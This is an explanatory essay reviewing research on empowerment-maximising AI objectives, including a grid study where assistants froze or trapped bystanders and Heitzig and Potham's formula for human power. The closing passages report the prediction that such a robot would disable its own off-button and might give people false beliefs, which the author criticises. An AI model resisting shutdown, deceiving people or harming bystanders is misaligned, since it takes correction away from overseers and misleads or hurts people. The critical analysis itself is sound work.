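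The researchers first had to decide what the agents should have control over. In Crafter they counted the agent's possessions but left out health, hunger and thirst, because control over health would include the ability to make itself ill. In another test, a simulated ant shared an arena with a ball, and the researchers applied the same formula to two sets of variables, so the ant maximised a different quantity each time. When empowerment covered all 42 variables, including the ant's joints and position, the ant walked to the middle of the arena, where it could go in any direction. When it covered only the ball's position, the ant walked to the ball.

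High scores can also be meaningless. In a continuous world without noise, trivial movements can carry unlimited information, because an agent can encode more bits in ever finer differences of position. Ji and colleagues therefore also judged their agents by other measures, such as the distance to the ball.

### Helping one person and trapping another

A machine could also maximise another person's empowerment, which is attractive because the machine doesn't need to know what that person wants. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tests how this affects other people nearby.

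Each test took place on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. A simulated user and a simulated bystander walked towards their own goals, which moved once reached, while an assistant learned to help the user. To estimate each person's empowerment, the researchers calculated how much the person's first move affected where they would be three steps later. They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of ability, and trained two versions of the assistant. One maximised the user's empowerment, and the other inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. The table shows how often the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

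| What the assistant could do | Maximising empowerment | Inferring the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Under the definition, any loss of empowerment counts, however small, so an assistant that helped and harmed bystanders equally often would score about 50%. Most of these figures therefore don't show that assistants usually harm bystanders, though the 96% figure does. The individual cases show how harm can arise. One assistant moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there for the rest of the episode. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them would not have helped the user.

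Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze bystanders because their movements interfered with the user's progress. The empowerment maximiser had less to gain from freezing them, because its calculation assumed that bystanders moved at random. If that is right, the maximiser's better record came from this simplification, not from any weight on the bystanders' interests.

One possible fix is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's empowerment. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The sum gave both people equal weight, and the researchers say there is "no ground truth as to who to prioritize".

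### A formula for everyone's power

Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an objective that covers many people and the long term. Their later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), derives a revised version from explicit axioms.

They begin with *C*, the probability that a person would reach a given goal if they had it, reduced for delay. A person's power in bits is then

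*I* = log<sub>2</sub> Σ *C<sup>ζ</sup>*,

where the sum covers all the goals the person might have. With *ζ* = 2, two goals that the person can reach for certain give log<sub>2</sub> 2 = 1 bit. Four goals with a probability of one half each give log<sub>2</sub> (4 × ¼) = 0 bits. With *ζ* = 1, both cases would give 1 bit, so *ζ* determines how much better it is to have reliable options.

The power of a population at one moment is

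*P* = −log<sub>2</sub> Σ 2<sup>−*ξI*</sup>,

where the sum covers all the people. Suppose that two people have 1 bit each, and that a machine could raise one to 10 bits by reducing the other to 0. With *ξ* = 1, *P* would fall from 0 to about −0.001, so the machine should leave them alone. No gain for the first person, however large, could make up for the second person's loss. With *ξ* = 0.5, *P* would rise from −0.5 to about −0.04, and the machine should make the change.

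Heitzig and Potham choose *ξ* = 1 in the earlier paper to protect a person's last binary choice, but this protects it only against a gain to one other person. If three people have 1 bit each, reducing one to 0 and raising the other two to 3 bits each increases *P* from about −0.58 to −0.32. In a world of eight billion people with 1 bit each, *ξ* would have to be about 33 to protect one person's last bit from gains to everyone else. The score would then depend almost entirely on the least powerful people, so maximising it would be close to maximising the minimum, which is one of Vidal and Delahaye's five goals.

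Adding a person also lowers the score *P*, unless that person has infinite power. For example, one person with 1 bit of power gives *P* = 1, while two people with 1 bit each give *P* = 0. This problem arises with only two people, although Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics to arise "in very large contexts".

Further parameters control how the formula combines power over time and across uncertain outcomes. The machine then maximises the result softly, choosing better actions more often without always choosing the best. This is meant to limit the damage if the formula leaves something out, which is similar to the purpose of a quantilizer. A parameter *β* controls how strongly the machine favours better actions. With *β* = 5, it is 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 times as likely to choose an action that scores one bit higher.

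### One number, several judgements

The complete objective has seven adjustable parameters:

| Parameter | What it decides |
|---|---|
| *γ<sub>h</sub>* | how much delay in reaching a goal reduces a person's power |
| *ζ* | how much better reliable options are than uncertain ones |
| *ξ* | how much priority people with little power get |
| *γ<sub>r</sub>* | how much the near future counts compared with the far future |
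| *η* | how important it is to keep power steady over time |
| *ρ* | how cautious to be about uncertain outcomes |
| *β* | how hard the machine pursues the score |

Somebody also has to decide which goals are possible and who counts as human.

The objective produces one number, but it isn't a single-quantity objective if the quantity is human power. Two people with 1 bit of power each have the same total as one with 2 bits and one with none, but with *ξ* = 1 the first pair scores 0 and the second about −0.32. The scores differ because Heitzig and Potham include a concern for equality as an axiom. Treating the final score as the quantity would make every theory that gives outcomes a number a single-quantity theory.

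Combining several judgements in one formula isn't a fault, and Heitzig and Potham openly call most of these parameters normative, so anyone who disagrees can say which one they would change. But the earlier paper lists each desired behaviour beside the design choice that produces it, so the formula's agreement with those moral judgements is weak evidence that power is what matters.

The judgements can also conflict with separability. Suppose *η* = 2 and *ρ* = 1. At a single moment, maximising the score then means minimising the average square of Σ 2<sup>−*ξI*</sup>. Suppose also that *ξ* = 1, and that a machine can give Ann either 1 bit for certain or a 60% chance of 4 bits and a 40% chance of 0.

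| People counted | 1 bit for certain | 60% chance of 4 bits | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann alone | 0.25 | 0.40 | certain |
| Ann and four distant people with 1 bit each | 6.25 | 6.15 | gamble |

Counting the distant people reverses the result. With *η* = 1 the gamble is better in both rows, which removes the conflict but also the extra caution.

The experimental evidence for the objective is still slight. Heitzig and Potham trained a robot in a small grid where a locked door blocked a simulated person's way. In all five runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and step aside, without knowing where the person wanted to go. This shows that the objective rewards opening doors for people. With only one person in the grid, the experiment couldn't show how the robot would divide power between people.

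For other situations they rely on mathematical examples and informal predictions. The robot would ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible, and it would avoid offering people more options than they could handle. In most cases it would also disable a button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. It might also give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if those beliefs helped them reach their goals.

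Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear whether effects like these are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power as the formula measures it. But this is a reason to accept the effects only if the formula is right, and a robot that deceives people and refuses to be switched off is a reason to doubt the formula.
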